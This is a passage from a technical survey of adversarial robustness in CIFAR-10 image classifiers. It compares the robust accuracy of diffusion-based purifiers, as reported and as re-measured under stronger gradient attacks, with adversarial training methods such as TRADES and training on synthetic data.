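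Their other theorem limits how far the purified image $\hat{x}$ can end up from the clean image $x$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lVert\hat{x}-x\rVert\le\lVert\epsilon_a\rVert+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_\delta+\gamma(t^*)\,C_s$$

where $\epsilon_a$ is the perturbation, $\gamma$ increases with the amount of noise, $C_s$ depends on the size of the score, and $C_\delta$ depends on $\delta$ and the number of channel values. Both terms after $\lVert\epsilon_a\rVert$ grow with $t^*$, which expresses the loss of content. The bound is never smaller than the perturbation itself, so it limits the damage that purification can do without showing any benefit. It is also loose. At $t^*=0.1$ on CIFAR-10, the middle term alone is at least 26, while the perturbation is at most 3.5.

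The best noise level therefore has to be found by experiment. As Nie and colleagues raised $t^*$, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at a $t^*$ between 0.075 and 0.15 depending on the kind of perturbation. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a stronger attack and found the same pattern, with a peak at about 0.2. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, also found that moderate noise worked best. They suggest that small values of $t^*$ do worse partly because a shorter reverse process makes the attacker's gradients easier to compute. If so, some of the apparent benefit of more noise comes from gradient masking.

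### How the measured robustness fell

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images using AutoAttack at L-infinity 8/255, averaging gradients over 20 random runs. With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, DiffPure had 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy. The best WideResNet-28-10 adversarially trained without extra data had 87.50% and 65.24%. DiffPure, which was trained only on clean images, thus appeared to beat adversarial training in both clean and robust accuracy.

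Lee and Kim attacked the same defense with 200 PGD steps, again averaging over 20 runs. DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy when they used Nie and colleagues' gradient method, but only 46.84% when they used a more direct one. Kang and colleagues got a similar 46.88% with their own attack. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (May 2026), Du, Hill and Cai computed exact gradients through the entire defense and used 100 steps of APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that sets its own step size.

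The table compares three of these tests, all with WideResNet-28-10 at L-infinity 8/255.

| Test of DiffPure | Gradients | Images | Purifications per image when scoring | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | 512 | 1 | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim | Through a shortened process | 512 | 1 | 46.84 |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 510 | 1 | 45.69 |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 510 | 50 | 42.75 |

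The drop of more than 20 points in 2023 is too large to be chance. The later drop is less certain, because a sample of about 500 images has a margin of error of about four points either way. Du and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing the attacks directly on their own 510 images. Lee and Kim's attack left 50.59% accuracy, about eight points more than the exact attack.

These figures are for a continuous model, in which the noise level changes smoothly. Du and colleagues found that a discrete purifier, which removes noise in a fixed number of steps, was weaker, with 35.29% robust accuracy across 50 purifications.

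Du and colleagues also tested a purifier based on an energy-based model, which assigns each image a number called its energy and learns to give clean images low energy. The purifier moves the input toward lower energy in 1,500 small steps, adding noise at each step. Mitch Hill, an author of the 2026 study, had helped design this defense and report its robust accuracy under BPDA as 54.90%. With exact gradients, its robust accuracy fell to 6.08%.

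Strictly, that result applies to a version of the network that Du and colleagues retrained with a smooth activation function. Each purification step already uses a derivative of the network, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which are zero with the original activation function. Under the BPDA attack, the smooth version had 49.80% accuracy and the original about 53.5%, so the change probably made little difference to the defense.

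### Why the early attacks failed

The main obstacle to computing gradients through DiffPure was memory. Software normally stores every layer's output during the forward pass and uses it in the backward pass. DiffPure runs a network with tens of layers up to hundreds of times for each image, so the attacker has to differentiate through thousands of layers. Lee and Kim could fit only 20 denoising steps on a graphics card with 40 GB of memory.

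Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which needs very little memory. It treats the reverse process as a differential equation and computes the gradient by solving a related equation in the opposite direction. The gradient is exact in theory, but the numerical solver makes small errors at each step, so the attack uses a slightly wrong gradient.

Other designers used BPDA with the identity function in place of the purifier. This works well against a purifier whose output closely follows changes in its input, but badly against diffusion. In Du and colleagues' tests, DiffPure kept 86.08% accuracy under BPDA, only about eight points below its clean accuracy. BPDA results are therefore very weak evidence that a diffusion purifier is robust. On photographs of faces, Nie and colleagues reported 90.63% robust accuracy for DiffPure and 0% for a VAE purifier under BPDA. The attack suited only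 the VAE, so this gap is not good evidence of how much more robust diffusion is than autoencoders.

Lee and Kim's attack computes gradients through a shortened version of the purifier. A diffusion model can remove the same total noise in many small steps or a few large ones, so they use few enough steps to fit the computation in memory, then use the resulting images against the full defense. They found that plain PGD worked better than AutoAttack, which left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy even with the improved gradients. This may be because AutoAttack stops at the first misclassification, which can be luck when the defense is random. Kang and colleagues recommend continuing to attack an image after the classifier gets it wrong, so that the classifier misclassifies it more often.

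DiffAttack, Kang and colleagues' attack, adds a term to the loss that doesn't depend on the classifier. If $x_t$ is the noisy image at level $t$ on the way up and $x'_t$ is the image at the same level on the way back down, the attack maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[w(t)\,d(x_t,x'_t)\right]$$

where $d$ is a distance and $w$ a weight. The added term pushes the reverse process away from the path it should follow. Because it applies at many noise levels, its gradient doesn't have to pass through every layer and is less likely to vanish.

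Du and colleagues solved the memory problem with checkpointing. Their attack stores only the image and the random noise at each step. During backpropagation, it recomputes one step at a time, differentiates that step, and discards the intermediate results. This gives the exact gradient with constant memory but takes about twice as long. An earlier attack by Kang and colleagues used a similar method, but Du and colleagues argue that the extra loss term and the adjoint method kept that attack from following the true gradient.

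Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) report in *DiffBreak* that every earlier checkpointing implementation they examined had errors. In some, rounding made the network run at slightly different noise levels in the forward and backward passes. Others averaged over too few random runs, or failed to reuse the same noise in both passes, which matters for purifiers whose steps depend on it. With corrected code and only ten attack steps, DiffPure's single-draw accuracy fell to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an earlier study that used up to 100 steps.

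### One draw, repeated attempts and a majority vote

DiffPure may give the same image different labels on different runs, so its measured accuracy depends on how many runs the tester makes and how the results are combined. Suppose it mislabels an adversarial image in 10% of runs. A test with a single run will usually record a correct label. An attacker who can submit the image ten times will succeed at least once with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. But if the system purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote, the label will almost always be correct.

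Now suppose the system mislabels the image in 60% of runs. A single run gives the right label 40% of the time, but a majority vote over 50 runs does so only about 6% of the time. Voting makes the more common outcome nearly certain, whether it is right or wrong. This probably explains why, in Du and colleagues' results, averaging predictions over 50 purifications lowered robust accuracy at L-infinity 8/255 but raised it from 70.00% to 77.65% at L2 0.5. Most images must have been mislabeled in the majority of runs under the L-infinity attack but in only a minority under the L2 attack.

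Using a single purification also makes small tests unreliable. When Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times, accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one purification, but only from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50.

The way an evaluation counts successful attacks can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Du and colleagues purified each of DiffAttack's adversarial examples 50 times. Measured this way, accuracy rose from 46.88% to 61.57% for DiffPure and from 54.69% to 67.65% for the discrete purifier. They warn against recording success at the first wrong answer during an attack, because an error caused by chance in the purification then counts as a successful attack.

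*DiffHammer*, a 2024 paper, measures the risk from repeated attempts by counting an image as correctly classified only if all ten purifications lead to the correct label. This represents a login system that blocks a user after ten failures. Kassis and colleagues add that a spam filter may allow unlimited attempts, in which case any random defense will fail unless its chance of error is almost zero. An adversarially trained network gives the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting the same image again.

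Kassis and colleagues compared the two ways of counting on 256 CIFAR-10 images, with ten purifications per image. The classifier was WideResNet-70-16, a larger version of the same classifier. They tested DiffPure and GDMP, which guides the image toward the original input throughout the reverse process. The table shows robust accuracy in percent at L-infinity 8/255. "Plain" means a gradient attack not adapted to diffusion models.

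| Attack | DiffPure, all ten right | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, all ten right | GDMP, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81 | 72.27 | 27.73 | 53.52 |
| Plain, in *DiffHammer* | 36.91 | not given | 31.05 | not given |
| DiffHammer, original | 22.66 | not given | 27.54 | not given |
| Plain, corrected gradients | 17.19 | 39.45 | 7.03 | 16.80 |
| DiffHammer, corrected gradients | 10.16 | 38.28 | 7.81 | 25.39 |
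| DiffAttack, corrected gradients | 15.63 | 39.45 | 3.91 | 14.45 |

Under the same plain attack, DiffPure's accuracy is 17.19% if the attacker gets ten tries and 39.45% if the defense takes a majority vote over ten purifications. These figures describe different uses of the system. The majority vote is the fairer basis for comparison with a deterministic network, provided that the defender purifies every image ten times.

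The majority-vote figure is close to the 42.75% that Du and colleagues measured with different code, a different classifier and more purifications, so two separate groups have found that DiffPure's robust accuracy is around 40%. In Lee and Kim's comparison, the adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 had a robust accuracy of 66.01% under PGD and 63.38% under AutoAttack.

### Can an attacker steer the denoiser?

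The table is also relevant to a disagreement about how diffusion purifiers fail. DiffHammer is based on the assumption that only some of the purifier's random paths are vulnerable to an attack and that gradients from the resistant paths mislead the attacker, so it concentrates on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues reject this fixed division, arguing that an attack with correct gradients changes what the purifier does on every path.

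Kassis and colleagues dispute the idea that the reverse process returns images from the clean distribution whatever input it receives. That would be true if the model knew the exact score, but it uses a neural network's estimate, and neural networks have adversarial examples. Their theorem states that following the exact gradient optimizes the entire reverse process toward outputs that the classifier gets wrong. The attacker does this without changing the network's weights, controlling only what the network computes from the altered input.

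The theorem doesn't establish how far an attacker can steer the process within a budget of 8/255, so it can't predict robust accuracy. In experiments with corrected gradients, DiffHammer beat the plain attack on DiffPure under majority voting by three images out of 256, but did clearly worse on GDMP. DiffAttack matched the plain attack on DiffPure and was about two points stronger on GDMP. The special features of these attacks therefore seem to matter much less than correct gradients.

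Kassis and colleagues then broke the majority vote with an attack that spreads smooth changes across neighboring pixels. Random noise hides these changes less well than abrupt changes to single pixels. The attack left DiffPure with 2.73% accuracy on WideResNet-28-10, even with a vote over 128 purifications. It was just as effective when the classifier was adversarially trained, leaving 0.78% accuracy. But the attack limits a measure of visual similarity instead of the change to each channel value, so its changes may exceed 8/255, and these results shouldn't be compared directly with those of attacks held to that limit.

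### The robustness that remains

DiffPure kept about 40% accuracy under exact gradients, while the plain autoencoder that Kim and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 kept only about 5%, even with a smaller attack budget. The sparse-coding defense had accuracy similar to DiffPure's, but probably against weaker attacks.

DiffPure does better against L2 perturbations. Du and colleagues measured 77.65% at L2 0.5 with exact gradients. In Lee and Kim's comparison, the best adversarially trained networks of about the same size scored just under 79% under AutoAttack, although they did better under PGD. Those networks were trained specifically on L2 perturbations, whereas the diffusion model was trained without any attacks. Adversarial training has a large lead at L-infinity 8/255 but little or none at L2 0.5.

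Randomness may explain the remaining robustness. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with a version whose reverse process adds no fresh noise, and robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They suggested that a predictable path is easier to attack. Yiming Liu and others also credit randomness in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), where they argue that it hides the classifier's weaknesses from the attacker.

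Lee and Kim's results suggest that most of that 31-point difference came from the weak attack. With their gradients and $t^*=0.1$, accuracy under attack was 44.77% for a purifier that added fresh noise at each step and 37.15% for one that didn't. At $t^*=0.2$, it was 50.43% with fresh noise and 51.29% without. The comparison is loose because their purifiers weren't identical to Nie and colleagues', but fresh noise in the reverse process seems to have disrupted the adjoint attack more than it protected the classifier.

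Randomness can also help without confusing the attacker. All these purifiers begin by adding random noise, and a prediction averaged over many noisy copies of an image changes more gradually than a prediction from one copy. Certified smoothing uses this effect to prove guarantees. An average over 50 purifications is almost deterministic, so the attacker's inability to predict the noise can't explain much of the 42.75% that Du and colleagues measured. That figure may still be somewhat too high, because their attack averaged only 20 runs per gradient.

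### Later purifiers and stronger tests

Attempts to improve DiffPure have often made it less robust to strong attacks. Guidance is the clearest example. It pulls the image toward the input, which preserves detail and raises clean accuracy but also preserves the perturbation. Lee and Kim tested GDMP with guidance based on squared error and on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. The figures are percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

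| Guidance | Clean | BPDA | PGD through the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70 | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| Squared error | 89.96 | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| SSIM | 93.75 | 74.02 | 6.88 |

The three versions look equally robust under BPDA, but an attack through the purifier shows that SSIM guidance lowers robustness by more than 31 points. The guidance raises clean accuracy by six points.

MimicDiffusion generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process, so the perturbation has no direct path to the output. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67% with WideResNet-28-10. Kassis and colleagues found that the original test had missed the gradient through the guidance, which requires second derivatives that standard software doesn't compute by default. With that gradient included, accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 purifications, lower than DiffPure's.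 Only 2.73% of images got the right label every time.

Lee and Kim's own purifier has been more robust so far. It adds and removes noise eight times, with little noise in the first rounds and more in the last, and combines ten complete runs. Clean accuracy was 90.16%. Robust accuracy was 55.82%, nine points above DiffPure under the same kind of attack. The attack again used shortened versions of the purifier, and Du and colleagues' results suggest that this overstates robust accuracy by several points. Eight rounds are also harder to approximate than one. Even without a correction for this, robust accuracy is about ten points below that of the adversarially trained network in the same comparison.

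Putting a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier made it less robust under Lee and Kim's attack. Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination was more robust than either defense alone. In Lee and Kim's tests, a strong adversarially trained network scored 69.03% by itself, 58.24% behind a purifier with $t^*=0.1$, and 52.97% with $t^*=0.2$. Kim and colleagues had found the same on CIFAR-10 with a plain autoencoder.

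## Adversarial training of classifiers and of autoencoders

Adversarial training leaves the perturbation in the image and changes the classifier, so that a small perturbation no longer changes its answer. Mądry and colleagues stated this goal as one optimization problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every perturbation within the budget. The inner maximization is an attack that searches for the perturbation with the highest loss on each image. The outer minimization is ordinary training, except that it reduces this worst-case loss instead of the loss on clean images. If the inner maximum were exact and training brought it close to zero, no perturbation within the budget could fool the network on the training images. A low reconstruction loss gives no such guarantee for a purifier, because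 that loss doesn't involve the classifier.

### The training loop

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a useful network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labeled images and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Run seven PGD steps of 2/255 against the current network.
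3. Compute the loss on the resulting images, using the original labels.
4. Update the weights to reduce that loss, treating the attacked images as fixed inputs.

The next batch needs a new attack, because the weights have changed and the old perturbations may no longer be the worst ones.

The fourth step treats the worst perturbation as fixed, although it changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds here, because the usual activation functions have kinks and seven PGD steps find only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

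For a linear classifier the inner problem has an exact solution. Let the score be $w\cdot x+b$ and the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The attacker can shift the score by at most $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, so adversarial training works with the reduced margin

$$y\,(w\cdot x+b)-\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$$

Adversarial training penalizes every nonzero weight, so it removes weights that don't help to separate the classes. In the earlier example with four gray pixels, the weights $(1,-1,0,0)$ contribute nothing on clean images and add a penalty of $2\epsilon$, so adversarial training removes them. The autoencoder also removed them, but because clean images never vary in that direction. Adversarial training can also remove a direction in which clean images do vary, if that direction helps the attacker more than it helps classification. An autoencoder trained on reconstruction can't select directions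 on this basis.

Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training works only with a large enough network and a strong enough attack. Small networks that could learn to classify clean images gave every image the same class when trained against PGD. Networks trained against single-step FGSM with large perturbation budgets learned to handle only the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces, and had no robustness to PGD. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD and used a network ten times wider than the usual one.

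### TRADES

The min-max objective doesn't distinguish between an image that the network gets wrong anyway and one that it gets wrong only under attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the two:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f)+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The robust error is the share of images that some perturbation within the budget makes wrong. The natural error is the share that is wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that is right but lies within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary. TRADES, the training method based on this split, has a separate term for each part:

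$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}L(f(x),f(x'))\right]$$

The left term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The right term measures how far a perturbation can move the network's prediction from its prediction for the clean image, whether or not the latter is correct. The inner attack is PGD again, but it starts from a tiny random offset because this term's gradient is zero at the clean image.

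The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. In a test by Zhang and colleagues with a small network on CIFAR-10, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.53% to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. With $\beta=6$, TRADES reached 56.61% robust accuracy under the 20-step attack, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network, which has the same architecture.

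### Why the robustness survives stronger attacks

DiffPure's measured robust accuracy at L-infinity 8/255 fell from 70.64% to about 43% as attacks improved. Adversarially trained networks have lost much less. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered the TRADES network's accuracy only from 56.61% to 56.43%, and RobustBench lists its accuracy under AutoAttack as 53.08%. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% for their network with 20 PGD steps, and RobustBench lists a network trained by their method at 44.04%.

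Adversarial training produces an ordinary deterministic network, so an attacker can compute its exact gradient with a single backward pass. The network has no rounding, random choices or long chain of denoising steps that would make the gradient harder to compute. This is one reason the first serious attack on such a network is close to the best that anyone has found.

The other reason is that adversarial training reduces the loss that a working gradient attack achieves, so it needs useful gradients to make progress. Networks trained on FGSM show that gradient masking can still occur, but it is much harder to learn by accident against a multi-step attack from random starting points.

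Mądry and colleagues' test results look as they should if an attacker can use the network's gradients. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 56.1% under one-step FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. With seven PGD steps, accuracy was 50.0% in a white-box attack, 64.2% when the adversarial examples came from a separately trained copy of the network, and 86.0% when they came from a copy trained on clean images. Knowing more about the network helped the attacker, which was not true of the sparse-coding defense or the oscillatory network.

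Methods called adversarial training vary in robustness. The method in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019) generates its training perturbations differently. It has 89.98% clean accuracy on RobustBench but only 36.64% robust accuracy, lower than the original method's. Robustness depends on how well the attack used in training approximates the worst-case perturbation.

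### Robust overfitting

Deep networks can usually keep training long after they fit their training images perfectly without losing accuracy on new ones. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed that past a certain point, further adversarial training makes a network worse at resisting attacks on test images, even as it gets better at resisting attacks on its training images. They found this on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and with both L-infinity and L2 perturbations.

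The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means measuring robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keeping the weights from the point where it was highest. Rice and colleagues found that this alone could match the gains from virtually all recent improvements to the training algorithm. Regularization and data augmentation, each used by itself, did not improve significantly on early stopping.

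The leaderboard scores fit this finding. The paper's network scores 53.42%, slightly more than TRADES and nine points more than the original method. But it is twice as wide as those two networks, so we can't attribute the whole difference to early stopping.

Because of robust overfitting, an adversarially trained baseline that ran for too long will look weaker than it should, and a defense trained only on clean images may beat it for that reason alone. Robust overfitting also suggests that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few for learning robustness, even though they are plenty for learning to classify clean images.

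### More images, most of them synthetic

Extra training images have since produced most of the progress. The table shows selected entries from RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at L-infinity 8/255, as of 2 April 2026. Robust accuracy is the lowest value that RobustBench lists, and both accuracies are in percent. In a name like WideResNet-28-10, the first number is the depth and the second is the width as a multiple of the standard width.

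| Entry | Extra images | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method | None | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) | Real, unlabeled | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) | 100 million synthetic | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74 | 66.10 |
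| *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) | 50 million synthetic | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 300 million synthetic | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Networks grew along with the data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of either. The comparison is cleaner among entries that share an architecture. With WideResNet-28-10, unlabeled photographs gave 59.53%, 100 million synthetic images from the 2021 paper gave 63.38%, and 20 million from the 2023 paper gave 67.31%. The quality of the synthetic images seems to have mattered more than their number, although the training recipes also differed.

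*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes how to use unlabeled images with TRADES. An ordinary classifier, trained on labeled clean images, first predicts the class of each unlabeled image. Robust training then trains a new network to match that prediction on both the unlabeled image and an attacked copy of it.

The synthetic images of the 2023 entry come from a diffusion model, which learned to generate them from clean images. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, used 50 million of the same kind to train vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They varied the share of synthetic images and measured accuracy under 40 PGD steps:

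| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.16 | 56.85 |
| 0.2 | 91.28 | 66.73 |
| 0.5 | 93.28 | 71.29 |
| 0.9 | 94.40 | 73.77 |
| 1 | 94.41 | 73.56 |

A network trained without any real photographs was almost as robust as one trained on the best mixture, and far more robust than one trained only on real photographs. Wu and colleagues didn't use early stopping, so robust overfitting probably lowered the result in the top row.

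With plenty of synthetic images, longer training kept improving robustness. A smaller transformer scored 71.31% under AutoAttack after 2,000 passes through the data and 72.52% after 6,000. A larger one reached 74.97% after 10,000, with 95.76% clean accuracy. Its AutoAttack score is higher than that of the top entry on RobustBench, but the leaderboard doesn't list the model, so the figure comes from the designers' own test.

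The diffusion model that generated the synthetic images was trained only on clean images and is of the same general kind as the one in DiffPure. Using such a model to purify the inputs to an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 gives about 43% robust accuracy. Using one to generate training images for an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 gives 67.31%. On CIFAR-10, a good model of clean images has so far been more useful for robustness as a source of training data than as a purifier.

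### Adversarial training with few labels or none

The right-hand term of the TRADES loss doesn't contain the label, so it can be estimated from unlabeled images, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out. Alayrac and colleagues (2019) used this idea in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, and RobustBench lists their WideResNet-28-10 at 56.03% robust accuracy. That is about three points above TRADES, which used a different network, and about three and a half below the other 2019 entry that used unlabeled images. A classifier still needs some labels to learn the classes, but the part of training that makes it robust can mostly use unlabeled images.

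*FUNN* (Vigouroux and Picard, 2018) does adversarial training without labels by training two autoencoders, an attacker and a defender, against each other. The attacker makes the smallest change to an image that raises the defender's reconstruction error to a set threshold, and the defender learns to reconstruct the original image from the changed one. Vigouroux and Picard then froze the defender's encoder and trained a small classifier on its codes, using labeled clean images.

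Vigouroux and Picard tested the resulting autoencoder on 1,000 MNIST images with DeepFool, an attack that sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. With 50 steps and the L-infinity distance, the attack succeeded on 4.13% of images, compared with 100% for an ordinary autoencoder. With 200 steps, it succeeded on 89.20%. An attack without a size limit should eventually succeed against any network, so the 89.20% doesn't by itself show that the defense is weak, but the 50-step test clearly stopped too early to measure robustness. Vigouroux and Picard reported both figures and remarked that papers on defenses rarely vary the number of steps.

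Under the L2 version, the success rate rose only to 15.25% after 1,000 steps, and the successful perturbations were much larger than those in training. Training without labels may therefore have produced some real robustness to L2 perturbations, but MNIST is too easy a dataset to show whether it did.

### Training the autoencoder on adversarial examples

A purifier can also train on adversarial examples while the classifier behind it stays fixed. Liao and colleagues' high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), from 2018, trained on adversarial images prepared in advance. It learned to make the classifier's internal features for a denoised image match those for the clean original, so that small remaining perturbations would not grow from layer to layer. Athalye and Carlini showed in the same year that HGD had no robustness to white-box attacks.

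Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, traced the failure to the way HGD had obtained its adversarial examples. The attack had targeted the bare classifier, so the denoiser never saw a perturbation designed to survive denoising. They applied the min-max objective to the autoencoder $A_\phi$ instead, with a fixed classifier $F$ behind it:

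$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(F(A_\phi(x+\delta)),\,y\big)+\lambda\,D\big(A_\phi(x),\,x\big)\right]$$

At each step, PGD attacks the autoencoder and classifier together, and only the autoencoder's weights change. The term with $D$ penalizes changes to clean images. The autoencoder for CIFAR-10 was a U-Net, which has direct connections from encoder layers to decoder layers. It was chosen because an ordinary bottleneck blurred the images and lowered clean accuracy.

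The table shows their CIFAR-10 results in percent. The attacker had full access to each system, and each figure comes from 1,000 test images. FGSM used a budget of 8/255. PGD took ten steps and probably had a similar budget, since it lowered the accuracy of the robust systems only slightly more than FGSM did.

| | No defense | HGD | Adversarially trained autoencoder | Adversarially trained classifier |
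|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.2 | 83.3 | 63.5 | 71.1 |
| FGSM | 22.6 | 18.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |
| PGD | 10.4 | 9.7 | 43.6 | 48.2 |

HGD's training included adversarial examples, yet it did slightly worse under PGD than no defense. Adversarial examples evidently help only if they are generated against the current system, including the purifier. When trained on such examples, an autoencoder in front of an ordinary classifier becomes almost as robust as an adversarially trained classifier, but it has lower clean accuracy in this comparison.

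Li, Tian and colleagues didn't test a version of their U-Net trained without adversarial examples, so the comparison with a clean-trained autoencoder is looser. Kim and colleagues' plain autoencoder kept 5.14% on CIFAR-10 at 5/255, so adversarial examples may add close to 40 points. But the training loss above also uses labels, which a reconstruction loss does not. In the sparse-coding study, training the decoder with labels accounted for up to 9.5 points without any adversarial examples. On these figures, adversarial examples explain most of the gap and labels a minor part.

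The practical advantage of keeping the autoencoder is that one compute-intensive training run can protect several classifiers. Li, Tian and colleagues trained an autoencoder with one MNIST classifier and then placed it in front of others. Accuracy under white-box PGD was 94.8% with the original classifier and between 88.2% and 90.9% with three other convolutional ones. It was 71.8% with a fully connected network, which processes images quite differently. Training the autoencoder with three classifiers at once raised accuracy with the fully connected network to 85.4%, although that network was not among the three. They did not try this on CIFAR-10.

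Later methods also train on adversarial examples, but with stronger purifiers. AToP corrupts the input with random transformations, then fine-tunes the purifier on the classifier's loss for adversarial examples. ADBM trains a diffusion model's reverse process to turn a noisy adversarial image back into the clean original. Both methods aim to correct a weakness of DiffPure, whose denoiser learned only from noisy clean images. DiffPure's evaluation history is a good reason to trust only robust accuracies measured with attacks that use exact gradients through the whole purifier.

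### A clean-trained autoencoder inside adversarial training

In *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) combined the two defenses by adversarially training a classifier behind a fixed autoencoder. They had first trained the autoencoder only to reconstruct clean images. The attacks used in adversarial training were computed through both networks, but only the classifier's weights were updated. This method differs from adding a purifier to a robust classifier after training, which lowered robust accuracy in tests by Kim and colleagues and by Lee and Kim.

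The table shows results in percent at L-infinity 8/255 for a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, with and without the autoencoder. For the transfer rows, the attacker used a separately trained ResNet-34.

| | Without autoencoder | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 83.75 | 82.34 |
| FGSM | 58.72 | 79.21 |
| PGD | 53.51 | 82.19 |
| AutoAttack | 48.45 | 82.20 |
| Transfer, PGD | 61.27 | 61.13 |
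| Transfer, AutoAttack | 61.94 | 63.96 |

The same table shows that the gain of almost 34 points under AutoAttack isn't real robustness. AutoAttack hardly lowers accuracy, a single FGSM step lowers it more, and adversarial examples made on a different network lower it much further, to 61.13%. An attacker needs no knowledge of the autoencoder to make those examples, and the autoencoder makes no difference against them.

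The threat model explains this. Li, Yin and colleagues state that the autoencoder must stay hidden from the attacker, and that attacking the autoencoder and classifier as one unit would significantly weaken the defense. As a safeguard, they propose preparing many autoencoders and picking one at random, as MagNet did before Carlini and Wagner broke it.

The autoencoder seems too small to model the image manifold. For CIFAR-10, it has three convolutional layers with three small filters each, or about 250 parameters in total. Yet it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a student network trained by ordinary distillation, without adversarial examples of its own, from 1.86% to 77.74%. Most likely, the attack was aimed at the wrong system.

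Li, Yin and colleagues also report that their method beats DiffPure under PGD, with 84.66% against 46.84%. The DiffPure figure is from Lee and Kim, whose attack went through the purifier. The two numbers can't be compared because they come from different threat models.

Under transfer attacks, the autoencoder's effect was small and depended on training time. With 200 passes through the data instead of 110, it raised accuracy under transferred AutoAttack examples from 62.79% to 68.02%. With 110 passes and a VGG-16 as the attacker's network, it lowered accuracy from 67.36% to 66.61%. The autoencoder may help somewhat against transfer attacks, but these are the easiest attacks to defend against.

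On RobustBench, add-on defenses other than autoencoders follow a similar pattern. MeanSparse modifies a trained robust network to filter out small deviations in its internal features, and a 2021 defense attaches a block that solves a differential equation. Both improved the AutoAttack score, but the gains disappeared when testers attacked MeanSparse with BPDA and the 2021 defense with adversarial examples transferred from the original network.

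| Adversarially trained network and addition | Network alone | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, MeanSparse | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, MeanSparse | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| WideResNet-70-16, differential equation block | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

The MeanSparse network in the top row would lead the leaderboard if RobustBench ranked by AutoAttack alone. An attacker can get useful gradients from an adversarially trained network, but anything added inside or around the network can easily make those gradients less useful.

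### Perturbation types not used in training

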